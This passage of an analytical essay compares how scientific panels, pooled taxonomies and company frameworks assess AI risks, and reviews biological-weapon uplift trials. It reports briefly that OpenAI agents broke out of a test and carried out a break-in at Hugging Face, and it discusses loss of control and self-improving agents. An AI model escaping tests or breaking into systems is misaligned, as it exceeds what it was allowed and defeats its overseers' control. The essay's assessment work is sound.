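Climate scientists have spent longer studying how the need for agreement affects a large group's forecasts. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer et al., 2007) argued that the IPCC's search for agreement drew attention to the expected outcome and away from extreme ones. Its main example was the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because the models could not represent it well and scientists disagreed about its size. The IPCC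 stated this, but a town planner who saw only the figures could easily have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case.

Brysse and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, found that climate assessments had under-predicted several key features of warming and over-predicted less often. From 1993 to 2006, for instance, satellites measured sea level rising by about 3.3 millimetres a year, whereas the IPCC's best estimate in 2001 had been under 2. Brysse and colleagues suggested that scientific norms help to explain this, because researchers prize restraint and moderation and so hold dramatic claims to a higher standard of proof than reassuring ones.

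A handful of cases cannot establish that panels generally understate risks, and the IPCC has also overstated them, as in 2007, when it wrote that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Sea-level projections may have been too low because the models lacked some of the physics, which would have misled a single author as easily as a committee. Panels can also correct understatement without giving up consensus. In 2021 the IPCC added that it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions, and labelled this possibility low-confidence.

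The argument applies only partly to AI. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which gives each government a chance to soften the wording. No government has that power over either AI panel. Bengio and colleagues also published forecasts and four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress, so readers could see the extremes as well as the middle. This is close to what Oppenheimer's group wanted.

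The AI reports have nevertheless understated how quickly AI changes. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues, using only evidence from before December 2025, wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of such tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, half an hour becomes between 100 minutes and four hours within a year, so a figure that is right at publication is several times too low when the next edition appears. This problem comes from reporting annually on a fast-moving subject, not from caution, and the UN panel's briefs are a partial remedy.

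Loss of control is a harder case because the two panels define it differently. In the February report, Bengio and colleagues mean a situation with "no clear path to regaining control", and they judged that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". The UN panel sets a much lower bar, requiring only that people cannot reliably control a system. Within months of the February report, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test. OpenAI stopped them, but the UN panel concluded that this gave no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents even today. The February judgement looks like the kind of underestimate that Brysse and colleagues described, but the incident did not refute it, because OpenAI regained control. Even so, a reader who took the judgement as reassurance about the coming year would have been badly served.

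### Too speculative, or too close to the chair?

The opposite complaint is that experts on AI risk give too much weight to dangers that have not happened. Hugging Face and CDT Europe made a similar criticism of the European Code, and it is worth asking whether it also applies to the panels.

The space given to each risk is a rough measure of a report's emphasis. In the *International AI Safety Report*, the eight risks fill about 51 pages. Loss of control has the longest section, at about eight pages, while criminal uses and unreliable output, for which there is far more direct evidence, have about five each. The critics are right about this emphasis, but it follows from the report's stated purpose of helping policymakers where scientific understanding is weakest, and well-understood harms need less explanation. The report also openly acknowledges how little evidence there is that current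 systems could escape control. The main danger is that readers will mistake its focus on the most uncertain risks for a ranking by importance.

The charge of speculation fits the UN's preliminary report poorly. Most of the report covers harms and benefits that already exist, and its clearest overstatement, on elections, is about a present harm. The panel does speculate in its long-term outlook, which includes "self-organizing and self-improving agents" and an exponential acceleration of the technology. It gives no probabilities for these and little argument.

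Bengio chairs the panel behind the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist known for her work on disinformation, and was among the thirteen experts who wrote the European Code. He has also warned publicly about loss of control for years. At least two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. The documents' agreement that loss of control is a serious risk therefore counts for less than agreement between separate groups would, for the same reason that the similarity between companies' lists does.

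There is less evidence that the chair's views override the text. Bengio stressed that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, in remarks reported by Reuters and carried in The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The panel's report, however, opens its summary with the benefits and gives far more space to jobs, rights and languages than those remarks suggest. News coverage may therefore make the panel seem more preoccupied with catastrophe than it is.

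The subject of the first brief is better evidence for the critics. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures as possible subjects. Its first brief was instead about loss of control, the concern most closely associated with Bengio. The break-in at Hugging Face is enough to explain this choice, since the panel had promised briefs on pressing issues as they arose. If the next few briefs also concern catastrophic risks and none covers child safety, the critics' complaint will be much stronger. The panel says its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

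The chair of the *International AI Safety Report* has the final say over its text, whereas the UN panel's 40 members are jointly responsible for theirs. A biased chair could therefore do more damage to the report than to the panel's work, and rotating the position would be a simple safeguard.

### The EU panel and its power to raise an alarm

The AI Act's scientific panel is the only one of the three with a formal route to enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. They serve renewable two-year terms. Every EU and European Economic Area country has at least one expert and none has more than three, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Most members work at universities. Their expertise includes testing models' capabilities, cyber offence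 and risk assessment methods, according to the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Future of Intelligence AI panel members announced*.

The European Commission publishes the members' biographies and declarations of interest, so conflicts are easier to check than under the UN's rules. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, was also an informal reviewer of the *International AI Safety Report*, so this panel overlaps with others too.

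The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert" in Article 90 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. The experts may send an alert to the AI Office if they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for having systemic risk. The second ground could cover a model trained with less computing power than the Act's threshold that performs as well as the leading models. After an alert, the Commission may, but does not have to, demand information, evaluate the model or order the developer to act.

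An alert concerns a particular model, so the panel cannot use an alert to add discrimination to the Code's mandatory list. Publishing a warning about a new kind of harm would have a weaker effect than adding it to the list, but signatories of the Code would still have to consider the warning when they search for risks themselves.

No qualified alert appears to have become public by early December 2026, but the panel's members have signed confidentiality declarations, so one could exist without outsiders knowing. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, on whether developers can still monitor their models, and on AI that improves itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where the EU was affected and what they changed afterwards. The Commission can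 send such questions without an alert. The panel's power to issue alerts will matter most when the experts notice a danger that officials have missed, or when officials would rather not act and a formal warning makes inaction harder to justify.

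## Lists built by pooling sources or by a consortium

Unlike scientific panels, researchers who pool published lists of AI risks do not have to assess the evidence themselves. A pooled list usually covers far more harms than a company's framework, and it shows how many writers have named each one. Consortia of companies and academics instead agree on a shared set of categories.

### How 74 documents became one list

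Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain a pooled list called the AI Risk Repository. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built it. In April 2024 they searched an academic database and seven preprint servers for English-language documents that classify AI risks. They also followed up references and asked experts for suggestions, which brought the total to 17,288 records.

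Two researchers screened titles and abstracts with software that learns from each decision and moves likely matches up the queue. Their stopping rules included a run of 50 irrelevant records, and they left 9,343 records unscreened. They nearly missed an important paper this way. The search had to find four papers they already knew of, and the first model they used ranked one of these several thousand places down the queue. A different model ranked it among the first two. They kept 43 documents. People have since recommended 122 more, and the team accepted 31 of these, so the repository now draws on 74.

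The researchers copied 1,725 risks from these documents, keeping the original descriptions. They sorted the risks using an existing classification, changed it wherever risks did not fit, and repeated this until it stopped changing. They did this twice because some documents explain how a harm arises and others only describe the harm.

The classification by cause sorts risks by whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the model's release. For example, someone who uses a chatbot to write fake election news causes harm intentionally, after release. The researchers attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to people. They placed 62% after release and only 13% before it, although a model can do damage while its developer is testing it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

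The classification by kind of harm has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unfair treatment, hate speech |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Leaks of personal data, attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | 2 | False answers, loss of a shared sense of reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Propaganda, cyberattacks and weapons, fraud |
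| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance, loss of autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Job losses, concentration of power, energy use |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Misaligned goals, dangerous capabilities, unreliability |

### What a mention is worth

The domains on AI system safety and on socioeconomic and environmental harm each appear in more than 75% of the documents. Only two documents cover harm to AI systems themselves, and 7% cover multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another. The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20.

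These figures are counts of mentions. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk was, so an entry about plagiarism counts the same as one about a pandemic. A low count can also mean that a danger is new, as with multi-agent risks, which few writers had listed before OpenAI's agents worked together in the Hugging Face break-in.

The total also depends on how finely the original writers divided their subject. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first 43 documents supplied about 770 categories of risk, an average of 18 each. Nine documents added in April 2025 supplied about 600, an average of 67 each, because their lists were more detailed.

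Pooling also carries over the biases of the literature. The researchers excluded documents that weren't in English and those about a single risk, sector or place. More than nine in ten of the documents date from after 2020. Some sources are related. The classification by kind of harm started from a 2022 taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, and the repository includes other papers from the same line of work. A harm that this group named can therefore be counted several times.

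Pooling sources can make developers' choices of risks look independently supported. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, analysed six risks and chose three of them (CBRN, cyber offence and sudden loss of control) because leading developers typically test for them. The repository's team added the paper to its sources in December 2025, so each of the three risks gained a mention that came indirectly from the companies.

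There is also some doubt about the sorting, because one person coded each risk, discussing difficult cases with the team, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. Even so, shared categories make it possible to compare documents that use different words. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a project in which MIT researchers mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of AI risks.

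### Pooling rules instead of research

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) builds its list of risks from policies already in use, eight from governments (the EU, the United States and China) and sixteen from nine AI developers. The company policies set out what people may not do with a model. The researchers read the policies line by line, extracted each risk by hand, merged different wordings of the same risk, and grouped the results from the bottom up. They avoided using language models for this, in case a model invented something.

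"AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)" sorts 314 detailed risks into 45 groups, which form 16 larger groups and four broad classes: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

One example shows how the list grew to 314 entries. OpenAI banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice that no qualified professional had reviewed. Google's policy for its Gemma models banned unlicensed practice in similar fields, so the researchers recorded these as shared risks. Google's policy also mentioned accounting and government services, which became two more entries that no other developer's policy contained. Bad accounting advice is hardly a separate danger from bad financial advice, so 314 is better read as a count of distinct phrases in the policies than of distinct risks.

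Governments and companies differed most in their level of detail. Governments tended to name broad harms to society and often missed specific ones that company policies covered, such as a chatbot that promotes self-harm. The risks they named overlapped partly because companies write their policies to suit the laws of the places where they operate. DeepSeek, the only one of the nine developers that serves the EU, the United States and China, covered the most categories of risk.

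Some of that overlap has little to do with safety. The risks in company policies included "subverting state power" and "undermining national unity". Chinese regulators have tried to make companies avoid such content, and the researchers describe these efforts as censorship. A company and a government can therefore list the same risk because the government can punish the company.

The companies also differed among themselves. The researchers grouped their documents into 13 sets. More than ten sets covered each of the main kinds of attack on computer security, but only six covered the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. Both findings date from 2024, before the European Code existed and before President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that the researchers considered.

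*AIR 2024* studies what companies forbid, so it leaves out their safety frameworks, which govern the release of models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's prohibitions each covered more than 70% of the 45 groups. The companies evidently recognise many more harms than they are willing to delay a release for.

### Categories that a consortium agrees on

A consortium can also build tests for its categories. MLCommons, whose members include technology companies and universities, did this with AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots. For version 1.0, released in December 2024, a working group settled on twelve hazards:

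- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation;
- indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm;
- hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property;
- sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as health or law.

The group assembled more than 24,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and kept the official test prompts secret so that developers could not train their models on them. Most grades depend on how often a chatbot gives unacceptable answers relative to a reference system made from openly available models. If the reference system gives unacceptable answers to 2% of the prompts, a chatbot that does so for 5% gets "Fair", one above 6% gets "Poor", and one below 1% gets "Very Good". Only "Excellent" has a fixed standard, which is fewer than one unacceptable answer in a thousand.

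These hazards suit a test in which a chatbot answers one message at a time. AILuminate has no category for an agent that evades its operators or a hiring tool that rejects applicants unfairly, because a single reply would not reveal either problem. This limit is sensible for a chatbot test, but it becomes a problem if a company or regulator treats the twelve hazards as a list of what matters, since the group could include only harms it knew how to test this way.

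The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, contains a broader list. The conference, a Beijing-based organisation, gathered contributors from companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Nokia, from universities, and from bodies including the British Standards Institution and SaferAI. A small writing group, mostly from Chinese universities and institutes, wrote the text using public information and the contributors' input. According to a disclaimer, the report does not represent the position of any individual, institution or country, so being named as a contributor does not imply agreement with each category.

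The writing group drew on existing frameworks, including the MIT repository and developers' own policies, and on model evaluations and incident records. It settled on five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. Like the UN panel, it left out military uses.

The World Internet Conference sorts these areas by how far the harm has progressed, which a pooled list does not do. It judges that the first three have already caused considerable harm, that effects on matters such as employment and education are building up gradually, and that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood. It recommends quick containment for fast and frequent harms, long monitoring for slow ones, and tests and thresholds before release for harms that would be hard to reverse. Unlike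 the companies' velocity criterion, this approach keeps slow harms on the list.

### How much of the pooled list do safety frameworks cover?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, used the repository to measure the breadth of OpenAI's policy. They compared its categories with the 24 subdomains and marked whether OpenAI asks for tests, asks only for research, or merely leaves itself free to evaluate the risk. They found that OpenAI asks for tests in three subdomains:

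- cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm;
- dangerous capabilities;
- governance failure.

OpenAI asks for research, but not tests, on three more: competitive dynamics, misaligned goals, and lack of capability or robustness. Its policy requires neither tests nor research on the other 18.

OpenAI also has three Tracked Categories, but they do not correspond one to one with the three subdomains. Biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks both belong in the first subdomain. Governance failure, meaning inadequate regulation and oversight, is an odd match for anything OpenAI tests. It presumably counts as a match because self-improving AI could advance faster than people can supervise it, but OpenAI measures the model rather than the supervision. Without this match, the score would be two of 24.

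In other ways, the count is generous. A subdomain counts even if OpenAI tests for only part of it, and Coggins and colleagues note that the company does not ask for tests on autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives. Saeri helped build the repository, so the study was not an independent test of it. But the study shows the rating for every subdomain, so readers can redo the count. Names are more reliable than numbers for matching subdomains, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page swaps the numbers that the papers give to cyberattacks and fraud.

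The next table does the same for the other lists. It places each harm in the one subdomain that fits it best, as the repository's researchers did, and counts partial coverage as coverage. It includes only harms for which a company has a threshold or tracked level, or which the European Code makes mandatory.

| Subdomain | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | European Code |
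|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | None | None | Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Chemical and biological weapons | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | CBRN; cyberattacks | CBRN; cyber offence |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Misaligned AI | None | Stealth and awareness of its situation | Loss of control |
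| Dangerous capabilities | Automated research | Automated AI research | Automated AI research | Automated AI research, within loss of control |
| The other 20 | None | None | None | None |
| Total | 3 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 4 of 24 | 4 of 24 |

Together, the four lists cover only four subdomains, half as many as the average document in the repository. The Code's total would rise to about eleven if its optional examples counted, because they add discrimination, abuse imagery, privacy, false content, mental health, concentration of power and the environment.

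The totals depend on how the repository's researchers divided risks into subdomains. Their definition of dangerous capabilities covers weapons development, cyber offence, persuasion, AI development and awareness of being tested, so someone could fit OpenAI's whole list into that one subdomain and give it a score of one out of 24. If the researchers had split cyberattacks and weapons into four subdomains (cyber, chemical and biological, nuclear and radiological, and other weapons), OpenAI would score three out of 27 for the same safety work.

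So the count is good evidence that safety frameworks are narrow, but it is a poor guide to which company's framework is better. It also gives every subdomain equal weight, though a framework that covered only the two most dangerous subdomains could be more valuable than one that covered ten minor ones. The repository cannot show which subdomains are the most dangerous.

### Asking experts to rank the pooled risks

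Members of the repository's team tried to fill this gap with the Delphi study of 272 experts reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts came from 37 countries and worked in academia, industry, government and civil society. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they included specialists from the British and South Korean AI safety institutes. They answered online from September to November 2025. After each round, they saw the spread of the group's answers and other experts' anonymous reasons, and could change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

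Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They did this once assuming that current practice would continue and once assuming that governments and organisations would adopt cost-effective safeguards. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity under current practice.

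| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, current practice | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Under current practice, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With safeguards, five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and "inequality and unemployment", neither of which is in the table. The ranking partly supports the developers' choices, because all three companies at least partly track the two risks in the table with the highest chance of catastrophe. But none has a category for concentration of power, competitive dynamics or false information.

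The order within the top five means little, because the averages differ by at most 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Averaging also treats the steps between severity levels as equal, although 1 to 99 casualties count as "substantial" and a million deaths as "catastrophic". A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm therefore scores 3, the same as one with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm, even though the second risk's expected death toll could be thousands of times higher. Ranking the experts' answers by the chance of catastrophe would have put misaligned AI, at about 17%, ahead of false information.

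The word "catastrophic" also covers very different events. A wave of fraud that costs $100 billion counts the same as a pandemic that kills a million people, so a 20% chance of catastrophe from cyberattacks and weapons does not mean a 20% chance of mass death. The researchers had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks exceed the lower figure every year.

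The choice of experts may push the estimates up. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. Specialists also tend to give extreme events much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. The researchers acknowledge all of this. The panel also overlaps with other bodies, since Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the Delphi study, chairs the EU's scientific panel and co-led the World Internet Conference's work.

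The experts agreed less than the word "consensus" suggests. The study applied its strict test of agreement to ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, not to ratings of severity. The experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. When all of them could name their three greatest concerns from the full list, the most common choice, cyberattacks and weapons, got only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity. The experts agreed more about responsibility, and gave developers of general-purpose models a high share of it for nearly every risk. This gives developers a reason to act on more harms than their frameworks cover, though not necessarily through release thresholds. The experts were not asked which safeguards would work.

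These estimates can be partly checked in September 2030. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then, the expected number that do so is at least 1.8, even if the risks are linked. Five years without a catastrophe would suggest that the experts were too pessimistic, but would not prove it, because linked risks could all fail to materialise together. Deaths and financial losses will be the easiest to check. For harms such as damage to democratic norms, people may still disagree in 2030 about whether the catastrophe has happened.

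## Testing the claim that AI helps people make biological weapons

The experts in the Delphi study had to estimate risks by judgement. For biological weapons, researchers can also run experiments. Anthropic reviewed the published frameworks in July 2025 and reported in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that every leading developer's framework mentioned biological risk. Hugging Face had called the danger remote months earlier.

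"This model raises biological risk" is too vague to test. Threat modelling narrows it to a particular user and task, which a trial can represent with, for example, untrained science students and laboratory exercises using harmless materials. A testable claim also has to specify:

- the comparison group, usually people who have the internet but no AI;
- the outcome, judged by someone who does not know who had AI;
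- the size of effect that would matter, fixed before anyone sees the results.

One such claim would be that novices with the model will have a success rate at least 15 percentage points higher after eight weeks than novices with only the internet. Researchers call this gain "uplift", and the best way to measure it is to assign people to the two groups at random. If people chose their own group, the most motivated might pick the AI, and their success would make it look more useful than it is.

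Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 novices to each group, and 10 succeed with the internet alone and 20 with the model. The gap is 10 points, but some of it may be luck. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from just above zero to about 20 points. The result therefore fits both the 15-point claim and the claim that the model hardly helps. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 7 and 13 points. That would be clear evidence that the model helped, but it would count against the 15-point claim.

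### The first trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an early trial for the research organisation RAND. Twelve teams of three played attackers and had seven weeks to write a plan. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots. Specialists scored the plans from 1 to 9. Plans written with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average, and if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

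Twelve teams are too few to reveal a modest effect. One chatbot also refused many questions, so the trial partly measured its safeguards. An extra team, skilled at getting round such refusals, scored highest, but mainly by reading scientific papers closely. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had AI.

In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI tested its own model, GPT-4, on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. External specialists graded the written answers without knowing who had used the model. On a 10-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25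 higher among the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that the differences were not statistically significant.

That verdict depended on a statistical correction. Researchers who make many comparisons will find some large differences by chance, so they often require stronger evidence for each one. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy. Walsh (2024) described the criticism that followed and warned that any company's study of its own model would seem to involve a conflict of interest. The correction reduces false alarms, but OpenAI pointed out that missing a real effect can be worse in a test for danger. The company could have avoided the dispute by choosing one main outcome in advance.

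### Developers' trials since 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic published a trial of Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results. The group with only internet access scored 25% on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic reported this as a 2.53-fold uplift. Every participant still made errors that would have caused the plan to fail.

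Anthropic specified that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and that one of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. These thresholds were more precise than anything in the earlier trials, but the upper one could not be reached. If the control group scores 25%, even a perfect score is only four times as high. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would also have been unreachable if it meant a gap of 80 percentage points.

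A ratio also depends heavily on the control group. If the eight to ten people in it had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the same performance with Claude would have given an uplift of about 3.2 times, above the acceptable level. Anthropic seems to have recognised this weakness, as it judged the result too close to the limit to rule out danger, even though it fell within the acceptable range. Other tests also concerned the company, and it released the model with stronger safeguards. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that Anthropic did not base its decision on the published thresholds alone.

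Few other companies were reporting such trials at the time. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for only Anthropic among seven developers, evidently not counting OpenAI's older study. Anthropic has continued to run them, and its reports on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) each list two. In a trial on virology protocols, participants with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the April report. The newer model seems to help more. But this result and the 2025 score can't show a trend, because writing a laboratory protocol is a different task from planning how to acquire a weapon.

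### Novices in a real laboratory

A written plan is only a stand-in for laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the laboratory work itself, run by the non-profit Active Site. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks used harmless materials and represented skills needed to build a virus. Half the participants had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

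The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio between these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

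Other measures favoured AI slightly. 69% of participants with AI succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model.

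The trial was independent of any one company but not of the industry, since the Frontier Model Forum helped fund it, as did the non-profit Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues report that the funders had no authority over the design. They also registered the main outcome before the trial started and kept the people who judged the samples from knowing who had used AI. These steps would have made it hard to distort the result without being noticed.

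Tests done on a computer had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. The one exception was a long virology task, on which novices with and without AI did about equally well.

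The most likely explanation for the contrast is that novices cannot always turn a good answer into good laboratory work. They may not notice when the model is wrong, and some skills are easier to copy from a video than from text. A company that relied only on computer tests could therefore overestimate the danger from novices. But relying only on the laboratory trial could lead it to underestimate the danger from people who use AI well. Two in five people in the AI group, for example, never showed the model a photograph of their work.

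Specialists had not expected the result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict it beforehand, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong records. The median prediction for the AI group was 27%, about five times the actual rate, and the virologists were the least accurate. This is a reason to be cautious about any risk category based mainly on specialists' opinions.

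Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After the trial, the median estimate among those who answered again fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents put the risk at 0.7% if a later trial were to find that AI raised success from 5% to 25%. These numbers are only judgements, but they are a practical example of falsifiable beliefs, because respondents committed to how far each result would change their estimates.

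### Where the tests break down

The main trials differ in which models they tested and in what result would have signalled danger.

| Trial | Models | Results published | Result that would signal danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Two unnamed models from summer 2023 | January 2024 | No set gap between groups; plans scoring 7 or more out of 9 counted as satisfactory |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, version from June 2023 | January 2024 | Accuracy of 8 or more out of 10; no set gap between groups |
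| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Uplift of 5 times or more |
| Hong and colleagues | Leading models of summer 2025 | February 2026 | None; the trial was large enough to detect a rise from 19% to 40% |

Company policies are often vaguer than the trials. In 2025 Anthropic's threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to "meaningfully help" novices. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes OpenAI for not explaining how it reached this conclusion or what results would change its mind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that leading companies' updated frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds.

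Baselines differ too. Anthropic measured success against what people could do with the tools of 2023, whereas OpenAI's policy gives 2021 as an example. Hong and colleagues used the internet of 2025 with AI removed. Suppose that 5% of novices could do a task with the tools of 2021, 8% with those of 2023 and 16% with a new model. The model more than triples the success rate from the 2021 baseline but only doubles it from the 2023 baseline. If both companies had set their limit at 2.5 times, only the company using the 2021 baseline would have to act.

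Many companies also rely on question-and-answer tests because they are quick to repeat. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most of the public tests. Low scores on such a test can be reassuring, but once every new model beats the experts, the test no longer separates dangerous models from merely knowledgeable ones.

Trials with people avoid this problem but take much longer. Four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026). By the time the results appeared, the models in the trial were at least six months old. In April 2026 SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, spent a week with early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that they outscored every human expert on its knowledge tests. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.1, which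 is several generations newer than the Claude models in the trial. These developments don't prove that a novice would now succeed in the laboratory, but the null result of 2025 cannot show that today's models are safe.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, brings together several of these complaints. It finds that developers' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, and that the current rules leave companies considerable discretion. Its nine recommendations include a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold. It also recommends that companies test the versions they give to trusted customers, which may have fewer safeguards than the public ones.

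A standard format would take little effort, and it would let the AI Office see at once that two companies had used different baselines. Someone would still have to decide how much uplift is too much, and under the European Code the developer proposes the answer for its own model.

### How much secrecy is justified?

Developers have a good reason to withhold part of this work, because a full set of test questions with a marking guide could help an attacker. OpenAI kept both private in its GPT-4 study. It also limited the number of participants, since each trial exposes more people to dangerous information. These precautions can make the evidence weaker as well as less public, because small groups produce less precise estimates.

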